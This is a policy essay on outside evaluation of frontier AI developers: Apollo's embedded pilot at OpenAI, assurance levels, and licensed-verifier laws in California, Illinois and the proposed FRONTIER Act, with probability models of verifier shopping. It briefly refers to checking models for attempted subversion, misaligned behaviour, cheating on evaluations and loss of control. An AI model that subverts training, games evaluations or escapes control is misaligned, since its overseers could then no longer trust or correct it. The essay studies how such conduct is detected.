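A simple calculation shows why the breadth of an assessment matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of OpenAI's models has attempted subversion, and that any evidence would be equally likely to be in each of five places, such as a training run or a group of internal users. If Apollo examined one place perfectly and found nothing, the chance would fall only to about 17%, and examining that place again would not lower it further. If Apollo examined four of the five perfectly and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 5%.

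Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion drawn from treating part of a system as the whole. Apollo can avoid it by stating the limits of its assessment, and the right to do so may be the most valuable term it negotiated. A finding of "could not determine" would inform the public better than a favorable finding based on one run. It would also put some pressure on OpenAI, which needs a clearer result to reassure anyone.

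According to Infobae, the outcome depends on talks between Apollo and OpenAI, and on Apollo's final report, which has no announced date. OpenAI can wait longer than Apollo, because each week of argument uses up part of a four-month pilot. A neutral person with the power to settle access disputes quickly would reduce this advantage.

### No standards yet, but two yardsticks

OpenAI has responded to its critics by saying that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. Anthropic had also written in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

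The practice is new, as both companies say, which explains minor flaws in the contracts. But it hardly excuses the gap between the announcement and the pledge, because Altman himself chose to compare the assessors' access with an employee's. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Outsiders have also published general criteria for judging outside checks, and two of these show where OpenAI's terms are strong and where they are weak.

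In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
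| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible, but the paper wants early trials |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

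People from Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, contributed to the paper that sets the standard used here. Apollo's pilot provides more access to information than any arrangement that Brundage and colleagues knew of in January, which is a real step towards AAL-2.

The pilot falls short of AAL-2 on the other two counts. The attestation rule can turn an employee's testimony into a company statement, which AAL-2 is supposed to rely on less. The pilot also covers only one training run rather than the whole company, and the three other assessors don't fill the gap because their tasks leave out subjects such as the security of the model's weights and how executives decide to launch. No part of the arrangement comes near AAL-4, because an assessor who sees only what OpenAI selects cannot rule out that OpenAI is deceiving it.

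Under OpenAI's plan, METR is examining the largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, and Chen indicated that Apollo has access to the same run. The levels do not capture this overlap. If the two groups worked separately and then compared results, this would come close to distributed verification of a claim about OpenAI's training, though both would still depend on the records OpenAI supplied.

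The other standard is AEF-1, which covers testing time and conflicts of interest, among other things. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, far fewer than the 20 or more that an evaluation often needs. The assessors at OpenAI have fared better, though not always.

| Work inside OpenAI | Outside staff | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | 3 | 6 days on site |
| METR and Redwood pilot | 2 | At most 16 business days |
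| Apollo pilot | 6 | Four months, or roughly 85 business days |

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had too much material to analyze themselves in a short visit, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. Six people with four months should be able to check far more by hand, unless they spend most of that time negotiating access.

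Goodfire faces the most serious questions about conflicts of interest among the outside assessors. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. That refusal is some evidence of independence, as Mowshowitz suggests. But Goodfire is also using its software to help OpenAI improve training, so it will be examining models that it helps to debug. Its findings could help make the models safer but still give outsiders only weak evidence about them.

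Even a thorough assessment soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Amodei pledged ongoing access, which would let an assessor follow a company from one model to the next. Apollo's agreement covers four months, and any checks on the training run after that depend on OpenAI choosing to continue.

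## Licensed private verifiers in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI chose its embedded assessors and can let their contracts lapse. A law could make outside checks compulsory, but few governments have enough staff to carry them all out. Some American lawmakers therefore want private verifiers to do this under public supervision. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private verifier that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers against set criteria. In 2026 California enacted two laws on private verifiers, Illinois made annual audits compulsory for large developers, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal licence.

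### A market for regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable enough to the public. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it, and requires each company to hire one. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients miss the target.

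Competition should reward a verifier that invents a cheaper or better test, but it could also reward one that is easy to satisfy. The scheme relies on the government to tell them apart by watching outcomes. This is feasible for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Even if the true risk of a disaster were 6% a year, a verifier's clients would have about a one in 20 chance of operating models for a combined 50 years without one, so the government could learn little about the verifier from such a record.

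The non-profit Fathom developed the IVO model and has promoted it to lawmakers. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Fathom (2026) praised it for setting one public standard, licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods. The verifiers in these laws have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which would set rules for their clients. An IVO mainly assesses a company and recommends changes.

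### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. McNerney, describes SB 813 as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to undergo an assessment.

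SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as they do not depend on the result.

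Each year an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding that could affect its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any company. Developers may hire an IVO mainly for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

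An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for AI systems, based on California law, and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law leaves the agency to identify criteria for verifiers instead of setting a safety standard for models.

The companion law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. From January 2029, they must register with the agency before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registration is not a state endorsement. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors must disclose the standards they apply, keep their evidence for ten years and describe any gaps in their access. They may not audit their own work. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to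 correct or contest the problem.

The auditor's report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The legislature also weakened the limits on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months of an audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit still has a reason to be lenient.

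### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue.

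The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. It mentions no licence for auditors, so developers seem to have a wide choice of auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift away from relying only on what companies report about themselves.

Like SB 53, the Illinois law lets large developers write their own safety frameworks. A company that promised only to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons could therefore pass an audit of that promise, even if its models were dangerously good at hacking.

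### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous 36 months. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. The auditor would not need a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate.

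Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If a verifier puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. A verifier who puts it at 3% would calculate an expected loss of $30 billion and fail the model. There may be no evidence to show which verifier is right, and the developer has a strong reason to hire the first.

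Developers would have to give IVOs access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including those involved in using models inside the company. Most evaluators now have much less access. An IVO would report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Federal officials or participating state attorneys general who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to review it.

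An IVO could not block a release. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on the response. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing access or misrepresenting facts in a report, but none simply for leaving a weakness unrepaired. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods.

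This leaves the government with few options when a weakness is serious but not yet an emergency. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. For imminent risks, though, the bill would improve on the White House's intervention over GPT-5.6, which had no published criterion. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and publish final orders, redacted where necessary, and other federal officials could not restrict a model on this ground by other means.

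The bill would also treat any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, and require a report within 72 hours. This rule would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which may have fallen outside SB 53.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act's IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifier? | California's Government Operations Agency | The same agency, by registration | Nobody, according to the official summary | Under Secretary of Commerce |
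| Must developers hire one? | No | No | Yes, if large | Yes, if very large |
| Who chooses and pays? | The client | The client | The developer | The developer |
| What can the public see? | The state's criteria for IVOs | Details of the auditor, not its findings | Audit results, under the law's publication rules | A summary and a redacted report |
| What does a bad result trigger? | Nothing automatic | Suggested repairs | Possible penalties, if it reveals a violation | A response from the developer, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
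| Can the state withdraw approval? | Yes | Yes | There is no licence to withdraw | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with others for a vote in December.

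The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would clearly override Illinois's audit requirement. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they regulate verifiers and place no duty on developers. States could still use general laws, such as the ones California is using to sue OpenAI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and enforce the bill's new duties.

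### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, are also private verifiers with public approval. Since the 1970s, borrowers have generally chosen and paid the agency, and American financial rules have relied on ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises. Many ratings issued before the 2008 financial crisis proved far too high. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

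In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied whether competition improves ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until a third agency, Fitch, took a growing share. In industries and years where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave more favourable ratings. Their ratings also less closely matched the interest rates that investors demanded, and were worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

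Safer borrowers would have raised ratings but should not have made them less informative. One explanation is that competition reduces the future profits an agency can earn from a good reputation, so it has less reason to protect that reputation and more reason to please its current client.

The finding is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. Who pays the agencies may matter more than how many there are. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies.

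Ratings can also mislead when every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) models a borrower who sees several ratings and publishes only the best. Suppose a bond's true quality is 70 out of 100 and each agency's rating is right on average. If the bond is simple, the typical error might be 1 point, and the better of two ratings would average 70.6. If it is complex and the typical error is 10 points, the better of two would average 75.6 and the best of five 81.6. Adding agencies therefore makes the published rating less accurate, much as privately testing many model versions inflated scores on Chatbot Arena. The model assumes that investors take the published rating at face value, though they could correct for this bias.

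Frontier models are very complex products by this measure. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. The FRONTIER Act would prevent the simplest kind of shopping, because the government would receive every formal assessment. But a developer could still sound out several IVOs before hiring one, and the bill does not forbid replacing an IVO that proves strict.

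Skreta and Veldkamp found that letting investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but could leave too few people willing to pay for them. Ordinary AI users are even less likely to pay for a safety assessment, so someone else would have to fund it.

### How many verifiers have to agree

Suppose five competent verifiers each wrongly pass an unsafe system 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the developer can collect all five results and show only the best, the system is rejected only if all five verifiers catch the problem. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the unsafe system passes 41% of the time. If all five verifiers have to pass the system, the chance that it passes falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

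If each verifier also wrongly rejects a safe system 10% of the time, the strict rule will reject safe systems 41% of the time, because one rejection is enough. Delaying a useful model does less harm than a catastrophe, but companies and their customers would not tolerate false alarms on two in every five safe models. A majority rule is much more balanced, because it gives the wrong result only when at least three of the five verifiers make the same mistake. That happens 0.9% of the time for safe and unsafe systems alike.

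These results assume that the verifiers' errors are independent. They would not be if the verifiers relied on the same data from the developer, as with a second team at Anthropic, or on the same benchmarks or testing software. Suppose that 5% of unsafe systems have a fault that the shared method always misses, and that each verifier independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so its overall error rate is still 10%.

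| Rule | Unsafe systems passed, independent errors | Unsafe systems passed, shared blind spot | Safe systems stopped, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier decides | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five can pass it | 41% | 27.5% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must pass it | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| All five must pass it | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

With the blind spot, the strictest rule passes 5,000 times as many unsafe systems as it seemed to, and is hardly better than a majority vote. Shopping among verifiers also becomes less effective, because verifiers who make the same mistakes disagree less often. If all five used identical methods, a developer would gain nothing by shopping, but five verifiers would be no more useful to the public than one.

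Licensing can make this problem worse. If the Under Secretary approved only plans that resembled one successful application, the verifiers would probably miss the same problems. Licensing groups with different strengths would be better, for example one that examines a model's inner workings and another that tries to break its safeguards. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Common standards make audits easier to compare, but they also encourage auditors to check the same things.

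The FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to hire only one IVO. The market might contain many verifiers, but verification would be distributed only if several of them checked the same company. But the bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a finding. If officials ordered these for a random sample of reports, including favourable ones, they would work much like the re-checks in Gujarat and cost far less than five full assessments of every developer.

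### Can the state stop rubber-stamping?

The greatest danger is that verifiers will approve almost anything to keep their clients. Few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold. If ten companies met it and five IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left.

Fathom answers that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must do so if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

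Whether the threat works depends on the chance of being caught. A verifier that cares only about money will be lenient if

*extra profit from leniency > chance of losing the licence × value of the licence*

If a verifier earns $10 million from leniency and its licence is worth $50 million, the chance of losing the licence has to exceed 20% to deter it. Disasters are too rare to create that much risk, but frequent re-checks could. If new competitors reduced the licence's value to $20 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Competition may have weakened credit ratings in the same way.

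The government also has to be willing to punish an important verifier. In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones, a small agency, from rating some kinds of securities under its federal registration for at least 18 months because of false statements in its application. The three largest agencies kept their registrations after the 2008 crisis, although their mistakes had been far more costly. If only three IVOs could assess frontier models, officials might hesitate to withdraw one's licence because that would leave several developers without a verifier.

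Lawsuits would put little pressure on licensed IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would protect them from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, a single verdict could bankrupt a small non-profit, and few would apply for a licence. But the protection covers carelessness as well as honest mistakes, so discipline has to come almost entirely from licensing.

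The state could instead assign verifiers to developers. Suppose five IVOs wrongly pass 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20% of unsafe systems. A developer that knows which IVO is the most lenient can choose the one that passes 20%, while random assignment would lower the average to 10%. Gujarat's successful trial combined random assignment with pooled payment, but none of the four American measures includes either.

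Congress considered assignment for credit ratings in 2010. The Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law ordered the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it. A verifier with guaranteed work may have little reason to improve. The state could address this by giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings hold up in re-checks.

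Pooled fees would be easy to add to the FRONTIER Act because large developers would already pay the government a registration fee. Congress could raise the fee and use it to pay the IVOs. The bill currently bans paying compliance auditors based on the result of the audit, but leaves the corresponding rules for IVOs to later conflict-of-interest regulations.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on the bill. She warned that a registry without such standards would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Supporters see registration as a way to develop the profession. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, backed AB 1405 and SB 813 as complementary measures. The Chamber's warning is partly justified, because a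 company could advertise that its auditor is registered, and customers might wrongly take this as a sign of quality.

According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone are not enough. The newsletter warns that too few firms may qualify, leaving new developers to wait months for an assessment while established ones can withstand the delay. The bill would exempt small companies at first by setting a high threshold, and it requires an annual report on the number and capacity of IVOs.

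But the shortage could arrive quickly. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. Licensing a single small organisation could therefore set the deadline for every company above the threshold. If others had not qualified by then, officials would have to license weaker applicants or excuse companies from the assessments.
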